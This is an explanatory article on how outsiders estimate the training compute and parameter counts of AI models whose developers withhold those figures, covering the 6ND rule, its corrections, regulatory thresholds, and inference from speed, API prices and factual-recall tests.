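# Estimating the training compute of AI models whose developers withhold figures

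## What is being estimated, and from what evidence

The training compute of an AI model is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Regulators, forecasters and researchers want the figure because it tracks what a model cost to make and, more loosely, how capable it is. Most leading developers no longer publish it, so outsiders have to estimate it. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) observed in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, that among the companies then releasing models specialised in reasoning, only the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute.

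### Terms and magnitudes

A large language model consists of a very large number of numerical values, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. During training, the model processes data, and software adjusts the parameters step by step to improve the outputs. Text enters the model as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Estimators write N for the number of parameters and D for the number of tokens processed in training, counting repeated text each time it is used.

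A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Compute per token depends only on the parameters the token passes through, called the active parameters. A mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, therefore takes about as much compute per token as a dense model with 50 billion parameters. For a mixture-of-experts model, N has to be the number of active parameters, because using the total would make the estimate far too high.

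Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Post-training is everything after that, and consists of fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches a model skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Pretraining took 90 to 99% of the compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, an article by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models. That share has since fallen. Erben and colleagues put post-training at roughly 20% of the compute budget of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025.

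Chip speed is measured in FLOP/s, or operations per second. An Nvidia A100 chip has a listed speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, so in a week at that speed it performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). People often confuse the total with the speed. For example, WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary of the EU rules, mistakenly describes training compute as a number of operations "per second". The A100's successor, the H100, has a peak speed close to 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about double that with 8-bit numbers. No training run reaches the peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is called its utilization, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method page for the group's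 database, gives 30 to 50% as typical of large runs.

One H100 running for 90 days at 40% utilization performs about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, which gives the middle column below.

| Training compute | H100s needed for 90 days | For orientation |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | about 30 | Small language models, with one to four billion parameters |
| 10^24 FLOP | about 320 | 10 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens |
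| 10^25 FLOP | about 3,200 | The main threshold in the EU AI Act |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 32,000 | The threshold in California's SB 53 |
| 10^27 FLOP | about 320,000 | Nine and a half months of work for 100,000 H100s |

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large model with public technical details, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is between the two legal thresholds. Meta used 16,384 H100s, which at 40% utilization would need a little under ten weeks. That is within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give as the usual length of a frontier training run.

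### Which computation counts

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* defines the quantity as the FLOP required to train the final version of a system. That excludes trial runs, abandoned branches and failed experiments. Erben and colleagues defend the exclusion by arguing that experiments add to general know-how, much as reading earlier research does, and do not directly contribute to the released model's parameters. The exclusion is also practical, because one set of experiments may serve several models, and nobody outside the company could tell how much of it to assign to each.

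The choice makes a large difference. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP on experiments and then 2 × 10^26 to train a very large model that it never releases. It then uses 2 × 10^25 to train a smaller model to imitate the outputs of the large one (the "teacher"), a technique known as distillation, and releases the smaller model. Counting only the released model's final run gives 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Adding the experiments gives 8 × 10^25, and adding the teacher as well gives 2.8 × 10^26, fourteen times the first figure. All three figures are correct, but the first covers only the training of the released model, while the last covers all the compute the developer needed to produce it.

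The gap between teacher and student can be wider in real cases. According to Epoch AI, training DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, took 3% of the compute used to train its teacher, BERT, so counting the teacher's compute would multiply DistilBERT's figure by about 34. Meta later distilled the small and middle-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

Some borderline computation belongs in the total. If a developer builds a new release on an older pretrained model, the older model's pretraining counts, because the new model's parameters start from the older one's. The computation a model uses to generate data during its own reinforcement learning also counts. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind system that learned Go by playing against itself. Choosing a move by search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took 10^11.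 Leaving out self-play would omit more than 99% of the computation, and the positions it generated had little value for training any other model.

Epoch AI and the European Commission differ on whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning text that one model writes for another to learn from. Epoch AI leaves it out of its estimates. For Microsoft's phi-4 it came to about 25% of pretraining compute, though Epoch AI calls that an extreme case. The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, tells developers to include it unless the data is publicly accessible. They must also include discarded output, so a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count all 100. The Commission does not require developers to count the training of a teacher model, or of the reward models that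 score answers during reinforcement learning.

In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute. At the time, fine-tuning usually added about 1%, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of among big models. Their advice is now outdated, because Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months.

The estimate should therefore cover the whole final run, including pretraining, post-training and the sampling that reinforcement learning requires. It should exclude compute used for experiments, teacher models and synthetic data from other models. Anyone checking a model against the EU threshold, however, has to add the compute used to generate private synthetic data. Database figures should also be checked for what they include, since Epoch AI records fine-tuning in a separate column, according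 to its method page.

An operation counts as one FLOP whether the chip uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, a rule that both Epoch AI and the Commission follow. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two FLOP, even though chips often perform the pair as one instruction. Some papers count the pair as one, so a reader who overlooks the difference can be off by a factor of two.

### Who needs the number

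Regulators are the most demanding users of these estimates. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities and so to pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose, as WilmerHale explains.

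California's 2025 law SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers above the threshold must publish a transparency report with each new model, and those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

The Commission expects a developer's own estimate to be accurate within 30%. Outsiders seldom get close to that, and even Epoch AI's best confidence class allows an error of a factor of three. Suppose Meta had kept the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B secret and an outsider had estimated it at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, within a factor of three. The true value could then lie anywhere from 1.3 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the EU threshold of 10^25 but could be on either side of California's threshold of 10^26.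 If the estimate were 2 × 10^25 with the same margin, the true value could be on either side of the EU threshold too. The same error matters much less to someone studying long-run trends, because at the fourfold yearly growth that Heim and Koessler report, a factor of three is under ten months of progress.

The thresholds may change. Erben and colleagues advised the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26, because 10^25 would cover too many older models. Anthropic, by contrast, has pushed since June 2026 for regulators to use 10^25, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's disclosure that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26. An estimate that gives a number and a range will remain useful after such changes, unlike a bare verdict of "above" or "below".

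### Routes to an estimate

The first step is to check whether the developer has published the figure, perhaps in a technical report or model card. If not, there are five ways to estimate it, and it makes sense to try them in this order.

1. Count the operations. For most language models, training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the 6ND rule. This requires the active parameters and the training tokens, and developers of closed models usually withhold both.
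2. Work from hardware and time. Multiply the number of chips by the length of the run, the chips' peak speed and the utilization. The chip type is often known or easy to guess. Developers tend to keep back how many chips a particular run used, and for how long.
3. Convert a cost. A reported cost, divided by the price of running one chip for an hour, gives chip-hours, and the rest follows as in the hardware route. What developers rarely explain is which expenses the cost covers: the final run alone, or experiments and salaries too.
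4. Use the developer's own comparisons. If a company announces that a model took ten times the compute of its predecessor, an estimate for the predecessor yields one for the successor. The missing piece is usually the predecessor's figure, and often also whether "compute" meant raw FLOP or included gains from better algorithms.
5. Infer compute from benchmark scores. This calls for the model's results on standard tests, plus results for many other models whose compute is known. A fitted curve then shows how much compute usually goes with such scores. The hidden quantity here is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability the developer gets out of each FLOP.

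Epoch AI prefers counting operations when there is enough information, because the hardware route typically depends on an assumed utilization. This preference makes sense when N and D are both known, but not when they are guesses. If a developer publishes its chip-hours but not its token count, the hardware route is better. Assuming 40% utilization when the true figure is between 30% and 50% gives an error of about a third at most, while a guess at the token count can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

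Cost ranks below hardware because using it also requires estimating an unknown price. Comparisons rank fourth only because their wording is often vague, and a precise comparison to a model with published compute should rank higher. Benchmarks are for cases where the other evidence is limited. A compute figure derived from test scores can't then be used as evidence of how compute affects test scores. Epoch AI marks such entries in its database so that analysts can filter them out.

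When the evidence allows, it is worth estimating compute both from operation counts and from hardware. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. For a closed model, then, most of the error comes from the formulas' inputs rather than the formulas themselves.

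## Counting operations from parameters and tokens

The 6ND rule estimates training compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For most large language models, the estimate is within about 10% of a full count of the operations. Larger errors usually come from using the wrong N or D, or from applying the rule to a model it doesn't fit.

### Where the six comes from

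Most of a language model's parameters are in large matrices. A matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters. Each token reaches it as a list of 1,000 numbers. The chip multiplies each parameter by one of those numbers and adds the product to a running sum for one of the outputs. This takes two FLOP per parameter, or two million for the matrix. For a whole model with N parameters, the forward pass, which produces the prediction, takes about 2N FLOP per token.

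Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter to reduce the error in the prediction. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online guide *How To Scale Your Model*, counts the operations this takes for a single matrix. The software calculates how the error would respond to a small change in each parameter and to a small change in each of the matrix's inputs. The second result is used in the calculations for earlier layers. Each of the two calculations takes a matrix multiplication as large as the one in the forward pass, which adds 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The backward pass therefore takes 4N FLOP per token, and the two passes together take 6N.

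Updating the parameters also takes some computation, but this happens once per batch of tokens rather than once per token. A batch can contain tens of millions of tokens, so Epoch AI advises ignoring this computation.

The rule also leaves out recomputation. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results from the forward pass and calculates them again during the backward pass. Repeating the entire forward pass would raise the total from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token. Estimates normally exclude the extra two because chips with enough memory would not need to perform them.

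### Checking the rule on GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, calculated 3.14 × 10^23 operations. The small difference comes from their more exact parameter count of 174.6 billion. Their figure is a good check on the arithmetic but a poor test of the rule, because they used the same rule. They left out the attention operation, which they estimated at under 10% of the total.

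*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) provides a better test by counting operations layer by layer, including attention, for six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The totals were 0.99 to 1.10 times the 6ND figures. This more detailed method also raised an earlier DeepMind figure by 9%, from 5.76 × 10^23 to 6.3 × 10^23 operations. Epoch AI compared operation counts with estimates from hardware and training time for a few models, and the two never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. Some of that gap must come from the hardware estimates, because utilization is uncertain.

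The rule can be far off for small models with unusual shapes. *Don't be lazy* (2025), a study of very deep models, includes one with 75.5 million parameters in 63 narrow layers, trained on 1.5 billion tokens. The rule gives 6.8 × 10^17 FLOP, while the paper's detailed count is 1.25 × 10^18, or 84% more. The rule was only 3% off for the 73-million-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues checked, which had ten wider layers.

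### Mixture-of-experts models

Kimi K2, a 2025 mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, shows how much it matters to count only the active parameters. According to the Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi K2*, it has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32.6 billion are active, and it processed 15.5 trillion tokens in pretraining:

6 × (3.26 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) = 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

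Using the total parameter count would give 9.7 × 10^25, about 32 times too much. It would also put the model far above the EU's threshold of 10^25, although its pretraining took less than a third of that. Other recent models have similar gaps between total and active parameters. *Kimi K3*, the model card for K2's 2026 successor, lists 104 billion active parameters out of 2.8 trillion, a ratio of 27. For A.X K2, a Korean model, the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives 33 billion out of 688 billion, a ratio of 21.

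When a developer publishes only the total parameter count, multiplying it by the share of experts in use underestimates the parameters used per token. Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters and sends each token through 8 of the 384 experts in a layer. Multiplying 1.04 trillion by 8/384 gives 21.7 billion, which is a third too low because every token also passes through parts of the model outside those 384 experts, including the attention layers, one ordinary dense layer and a shared expert in each of the other 60 layers.

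The parameters in the shared experts and the routers can be counted from the published dimensions. Each expert has three matrices of 7,168 × 2,048, or 44 million parameters. One shared expert in each of 60 layers comes to 2.6 billion parameters, or 8% of the active total. The router, which chooses the experts for each token, needs one matrix of 7,168 × 384 per layer. All the routers together have about 165 million parameters, or 0.5% of the active total, which is small enough to ignore. Sending tokens between chips to reach their experts takes time, which lowers utilization, but it adds almost nothing to the FLOP count.

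### Attention and long contexts

In the attention operation, the model compares each token with the earlier tokens in the same sequence and combines information from them. This work involves no parameters, so 6ND misses it. It also grows with the context length, meaning the number of tokens in a sequence. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the cost of the forward pass, and multiplying by three to include the backward pass gives:

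attention FLOP per token ≈ 6 × layers × context length × model width

The model width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on Llama 3.1 405B, reports 126 layers and a width of 16,384. At 8,192 tokens of context, the attention term is 1.0 × 10^11 FLOP per token. The parameters account for 6N, or 2.4 × 10^12, so attention adds about 4%. At 131,072 tokens, the context is 16 times longer and attention adds about 67%. For dense models with standard proportions, dividing the context length by 12 times the width estimates this percentage, and it gives the same two figures here.

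Some sources, including How To Scale Your Model, use 12 instead of 6 in the attention term because they count a comparison between every pair of tokens in the sequence. A language model that predicts the next token can use only the tokens before it, on average half the sequence, so half of those comparisons contribute nothing. The factor of 6 therefore better measures the necessary computation. With 12, the additions for Llama would be 8% and 134%. The choice hardly matters at short contexts, but when comparing two estimates for a model trained on long sequences, it helps to check which factor each one used.

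The context length in the formula has to be the one used in training, which is often much shorter than the advertised one. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 almost entirely on sequences of 4,096 tokens. Only 60 billion tokens came in sequences of 32,000, and the developer then extended the context window to 128,000 with a technique that adjusts how the model represents positions. At 4,096 tokens, the attention term adds about 5% to the estimate. Using the advertised window would add about 176% and give 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP instead of the correct figure of about 3.2 × 10^24.

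If a developer trained in stages with different sequence lengths, each stage needs its own attention term, weighted by its share of the tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B at both 8,192 and 131,072 tokens. If 5% of the tokens had come in the long sequences, attention would have added about 7% overall. This figure would be slightly too high, because Meta blocked attention between separate documents in the same sequence, which reduces the compute needed for sequences made up of many short documents.

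The standard term can be far too large for newer designs. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), 69 of Kimi K3's 93 layers use linear attention. Such a layer keeps a summary of fixed size instead of attending to every earlier token, so its compute per token doesn't grow with context length. Only the other 24 layers belong in the term, and counting all 93 would make it almost four times too large.

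### Which parameters and tokens to count

A language model's input table has one row of parameters for each token in its vocabulary. Looking up a row takes no arithmetic, so the table shouldn't count towards N. At the output, the model multiplies its final result by a matrix of the same size to get a score for every possible next token, so that matrix does count. Some models use the same matrix for both purposes, in which case it counts once.

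In large models, the input table makes little difference. It holds 2.1 billion of Llama 3.1's 405 billion parameters, or 0.5%. The share would be 3.6% for A.X K2, which has a larger vocabulary and fewer active parameters. The table matters more in small models. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), the two vocabulary matrices hold between 15% and 67% of all parameters. At the upper end, using the total for N would overstate compute by about half, and leaving out both matrices, as Kaplan and colleagues did, would understate it by about half. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) uses the count that matches the arithmetic, which includes the output matrix and leaves out the input table.

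D can be larger or smaller than the dataset. Three passes over 5 trillion tokens make D 15 trillion. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on only 40% of the documents in its filtered web crawl, so using the crawl's full size would overestimate D. A published total may also leave out some stages of training. The Kimi Team describes training on 460 billion tokens towards the end of pretraining, which seem to be in addition to its published total of 15.5 trillion. If so, they add 3%.

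Fine-tuning examples vary in length, and developers often pad the shorter ones with blank tokens to make them all equally long. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) includes this padding in its compute figures and multiplies by the number of passes over the examples. Padding a 1,000-token example to 4,000 tokens quadruples the compute it requires. Padding seldom matters in pretraining, where developers usually pack documents end to end. In reinforcement learning, a model generates text for its own training. Generating this text takes only a forward pass, so the factor for that part is 2 instead of 6.

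### Frozen parts and encoders

Developers sometimes freeze part of a model, leaving its parameters unchanged while they train the rest. The factor of six then no longer applies to the frozen part, and the correct factor depends on where that part is in the model.

- If nothing before the frozen part is in training, the part needs only a forward pass, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token. A frozen image encoder that feeds a language model is the usual case.
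- If something before it is in training, the error signal has to travel back through the frozen part, which takes another 2 FLOP and makes 4 in all. This happens when a developer trains a new image encoder in front of a frozen language model.

These factors cover only the new training run, so any earlier training of the frozen part has to be added.

Image and audio encoders need a separate calculation because they process a different number of tokens from the language model. Suppose an encoder with 1 billion parameters divides an image into 4,096 patches and condenses them into 1,024 tokens for a language model with 30 billion active parameters. Training on one image takes 6 × 10^9 × 4,096, or 2.5 × 10^13 FLOP, in the encoder. The language model takes 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 1,024, or 1.8 × 10^14 FLOP. The encoder adds 13% to the language model's compute for each image. If images supply a tenth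 of the language model's tokens, the encoder adds about 1.3% to the compute for the whole run, or 0.4% if its weights are frozen.

The same approach works for older text models with an encoder for the input and a decoder for the output. In Google's T5, each token passes through only about half of the parameters, so Brown and colleagues used 3 FLOP per parameter per token. For the 11-billion-parameter version and a trillion tokens, that gives 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, half the 6ND estimate.

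The rule greatly underestimates compute when a model uses the same parameters many times on one input. Convolutional networks, which some image encoders contain, apply the same small filter at every position across the picture. A layer with 16 filters of size 5 × 5 × 5 has 2,000 parameters. If it produces outputs at 200 × 200 positions, its forward pass takes 2 × 2,000 × 40,000, or 1.6 × 10^8 FLOP, whereas counting 2 FLOP per parameter would give 4,000. Epoch AI's method page has the wrong formula for convolutional layers. It squares the image's height and width and omits the filter size, which gives about 10^12 FLOP for this layer, more than 6,000 times too much. The table of layers in the group's older article has the correct formula, but the worked example below it repeats the mistake. In language models that run the same layers several times for each token, those layers should likewise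 be counted once per run.

### Multiply-adds

In their specifications, chip makers count a multiply-add (a multiplication and the addition that follows it) as two operations. A paper that counts it as one reports about 3ND, half the figure an estimator needs.

The simplest way to tell whether a source counted FLOP or multiply-adds is to divide its reported compute by N × D. A result near 6 means it counted FLOP, while a result near 3 usually means it counted multiply-adds and the figure needs doubling. T5 is an exception because its 3 comes from having a separate encoder and decoder, so it helps to check for that architecture before doubling.

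Kaplan and colleagues call the 2N of the forward pass "add-multiply operations", although the 2 already counts the addition and the multiplication separately. A reader who doubled the count again would get 12ND instead of 6ND.

Profilers, software tools that count the operations a model performs, require extra care. Some count a multiply-add as one operation instead of two. Epoch AI found that the profilers it tried worked for the forward pass but were unreliable when the backward pass was included. It is safer to check the tool's convention on a single matrix of known size, measure only the forward pass, and multiply that count by three to account for the backward pass.

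### Checklist of corrections

The right-hand column shows how each correction changes a simple estimate of 6 × total parameters × dataset size, except where an entry gives a different starting point.

| Check | When it applies | Direction and typical size |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | Mixture-of-experts models | Down, by a factor of 20 to 30 in recent models |
| Shared layers | Active count inferred from the share of experts in use | Up by about half for Kimi K2 |
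| Attention | All models, but mainly long training contexts | Up about 4–5% at 4,000–8,000 tokens; up 67% at 131,072 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Linear attention | Models that use it in some layers | Attention term down, to about a quarter for Kimi K3 |
| Input vocabulary table | Mainly small models | Down 0.5–4% in large models, up to a third in small ones |
| Repeated data | More than one pass over the dataset | Up, in proportion to the number of passes |
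| Unused data | Training on only part of the dataset | Down, in proportion to the part left out |
| Padding | Fine-tuning on examples of different lengths | Up, by the ratio of padded to original length |
| Frozen parts | Parameters that stay fixed during training | Down by one third or two thirds for those parts |
| Image and audio encoders | N covers only the language model | Up, often by a few percent or less |
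| Separate encoder and decoder | Models such as T5 | Down by about half |
| Reused parameters | Convolutional networks, repeated layers | Up, by the number of uses per input; can be a factor of thousands |
| Multiply-adds | Source counts each pair as one operation | Double the source's figure |
| Recomputation | Source counts everything the chips performed | Source's figure down by up to a quarter |

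## Estimating the parameter count of a closed model

When a developer withholds the parameter count used in the 6ND rule, outsiders infer it from how fast the model generates text, how much the developer charges for it, and how many obscure facts it can recall. Occasionally a leak or a later release of the model reveals the count. Some of this evidence reflects the number of active parameters, and some the total number.

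### Generation speed

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips must read every active parameter from memory. Speed therefore depends on memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chips can read per second. An H100 can read up to 3.35 terabytes per second. Suppose a model runs on eight H100s with one byte per parameter, and a user receives 100 tokens per second:

8 × 3.35 TB/s ÷ 100 tokens/s = 0.268 TB per token

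The model can have at most 268 billion active parameters if each is stored in one byte, 536 billion at half a byte (4 bits), or 134 billion at two bytes. These limits assume that the chips read memory at their peak rate. At 70% of that rate, the one-byte limit would be 188 billion.

The calculation also assumes a single user. In practice, developers process many requests together in a batch, so that the chips can read the parameters once and produce a token for every request. In a mixture-of-experts model, different tokens use different experts, so with a large batch the chips have to read all the parameters and not just the active ones, as the engineer Reiner Pope explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast. If Kimi K2's router spread tokens evenly over the 384 experts in a layer, a batch of 32 tokens would use about half of them, and a batch of 256 would use more than 99%. With large batches, the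 268 billion is therefore an upper limit on total parameters, and the active count must be well below it.

The chips also have to read the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for the earlier tokens in each conversation. For Llama 3.1 405B, the cache takes about 258 kilobytes per token of context at one byte per number. Thirty-two conversations of 8,000 tokens each would need 66 GB. The eight chips can read 268 GB for each step, which leaves about 200 GB for parameters.

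Speculative decoding raises the limit. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the large model accepts enough of the draft to produce three tokens per pass on average, the limit triples to about 800 billion.

Using more chips also raises the limit. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 newer chips, has a combined memory bandwidth of 576 TB/s, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming*. At 100 tokens per second, the limit for one rack is 5.8 trillion one-byte parameters, which rules out very few models. Real speeds rise less than bandwidth does, because the chips have to exchange results at every layer. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) presents a fuller model of inference speed that includes arithmetic, memory, network bandwidth and delays. It searches for the batch size and the division of work between chips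 that give the highest speed at a given cost. An outsider using this model still has to guess the hardware.

Generation speed is useful mainly for ruling out large models. If a developer serves a model at 300 tokens per second on known hardware, the model can't be very big. Slow generation is much weaker evidence that a model is large, because the developer may be running a small model in large batches to save money.

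### API price

Developers sell access to their models through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests, and charge per million tokens. Getting from the price to the parameter count requires assumptions about the profit margin, the cost of a chip-hour and the utilization. The calculation is simplest for input tokens. The model processes many of them in parallel, so arithmetic sets the cost, at 2 FLOP per active parameter per token:

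N = price × (1 − margin) ÷ cost of a chip-hour × 3,600 × peak speed × utilization ÷ (2 × 10^6)

The price here is for a million tokens, which is where the 10^6 comes from.

The best-known estimates of this kind combine price with speed. Erdil (2024) noted in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that OpenAI's GPT-4o generated 100 to 150 tokens per second and cost $10 per million output tokens, while its predecessor GPT-4 Turbo generated at most 55 tokens per second and cost $30. He calculated the speed and cost of running GPT-4 and hypothetical smaller versions of it on Nvidia H200 chips at $3 per chip-hour. He concluded that GPT-4o had about an eighth of GPT-4's parameters, or around 200 billion in total, and warned that this "could easily be off by a factor of 2". Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated about 60 tokens per second and cost $15. Erdil guessed that it had 400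 billion parameters, partly because its speed hardly dropped with 100,000 tokens of context.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, applied similar reasoning to newer models in 2026. Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.8. Nesov assumed that Anthropic ran it on Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, at $1.23 per chip-hour, a peak speed of 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s and 60% utilization. At an 89% margin on input tokens, serving a million of them would cost $0.55, which buys 0.45 chip-hours, or about 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP. This implies roughly 630 billion active parameters.

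The estimate depends heavily on the margin. The same formula gives 1.1 trillion parameters at 80% and 285 billion at 95%. Halving the assumed utilization would halve the estimate.

Nesov started with a guess of 650 billion active parameters and used API prices to check whether the implied margin was plausible. He explained in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the guess went with an assumption about training compute, roughly what 50,000 H100s could supply. The implied margin across all token types was 83–84%, which fitted reports of a margin above 80%. But 400 billion active parameters would imply a margin of 87–89%, which fits those reports just as well, and Nesov has since lowered his guess to about 450 billion. His figure also can't be used as N in an independent compute estimate, because it already depends on an assumption about compute.

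Comparing speeds gives a very different answer for the same family of models. OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models, has listed Amazon's cloud as generating 1,748 tokens per second with gpt-oss-120b and 57 with Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is an open model with 5.1 billion active parameters at about 4 bits each, so its parameters account for roughly 4.5 TB/s of memory traffic at that speed. With the same memory traffic, Opus 4.5 would have about 78 billion active parameters at one byte each, an eighth of Nesov's original guess. The comparison is unreliable because Amazon probably doesn't run the two models on the same number of chips or in equally large batches.

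Output prices are harder to interpret than input prices because the cost of generating text depends on memory traffic, which varies with batch size and context length. Nesov calculates that an output token costs Anthropic 16 times as much as an input token, but Anthropic charges only five times as much. Anyone who applied the same margin to both prices would therefore get two different size estimates for the same model.

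Open models, whose sizes are public, can be used to test the method, and the results are discouraging. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compared the prices of large open models with their parameter counts and found no simple relationship between price and total parameters. Models with similar active parameter counts also had different prices. Many companies that host these models set their prices close to the original developer's, whatever their own costs. Closed developers also have different pricing policies. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI doubles its input price for requests above 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic charges the same rate at any length.

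A plausible price is therefore only weak evidence for a size estimate. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) calculated that a model with 400 to 800 billion parameters would cost $1–2 per million generated tokens to run, and found this roughly in line with OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices after a markup. A model half that size with twice the markup would fit those prices equally well.

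### What a model's answers reveal

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) and other published research show that an API's outputs can reveal a model's internal width, but the width alone does not determine the parameter count.

A closed model's parameter count can also be estimated from how many facts it can recall. Unlike the answer to a reasoning problem, a fact such as the year a minor university opened can't be worked out. The model has to store it in its parameters, which hold roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge each. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions, on subjects from capital cities to the research fields of little-known computer scientists, and tested 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters on them. Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameter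 count. Li fitted a line to these results and used it to estimate a closed model's parameter count from its accuracy.

To test the line, Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two. The 90% interval was a factor of 3.2 in either direction. Some misses were much larger. The line gave 18 billion parameters for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, and 490 billion for Nemotron-70B.

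Because the line is so shallow, a difference of five points in accuracy doubles or halves the estimate. Refusals are therefore a serious problem, since they count the same as not knowing the answer. With reasoning turned off, Li's estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 are 892 billion, 1.3 trillion, 538 billion and 236 billion parameters. The later models declined to answer more often, so Li doesn't think they shrank and treats the figures for models that refuse often as lower bounds.

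The scoring rules affect the estimate even more. The first version of Li's paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, a figure that spread widely on social media. Sturgeon and Chan (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis and found two main problems. The first was that Li deducted a point for each wrong answer, but the code raised any negative score on a difficulty level to zero, contrary to what the paper said. Small models guess a lot, so this raised their scores and flattened the line relating accuracy to size. With a flatter line, a small lead in accuracy over the largest open models implies a far larger parameter count. The second problem was that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong reference answers, often because two researchers or places shared a name.

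Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. Li has since dropped the penalty for wrong answers and removed 89 questions, and the estimate is now 4.7 trillion.

| Model | Li, first version | Sturgeon and Chan | Li, current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 4.7 trillion |
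| GPT-5 | 4.1 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 2.0 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 740 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.7 trillion | 660 billion | 770 billion |
| Grok-4.20 | 540 billion | 770 billion | 690 billion |

Even the order of the models changes, with Opus 4.7 more than twice the size of Sonnet 4.6 in the first column and slightly smaller in the last. Sturgeon and Chan accept that recall rises steadily with size among open models, but they don't treat their own estimate of 1.5 trillion parameters as reliable. Li's interval for GPT-5.5, from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, is probably too narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty over how to score the test. Only two of the open models used to fit the line have more than about a trillion parameters, so estimates for the largest closed models are also extrapolations.

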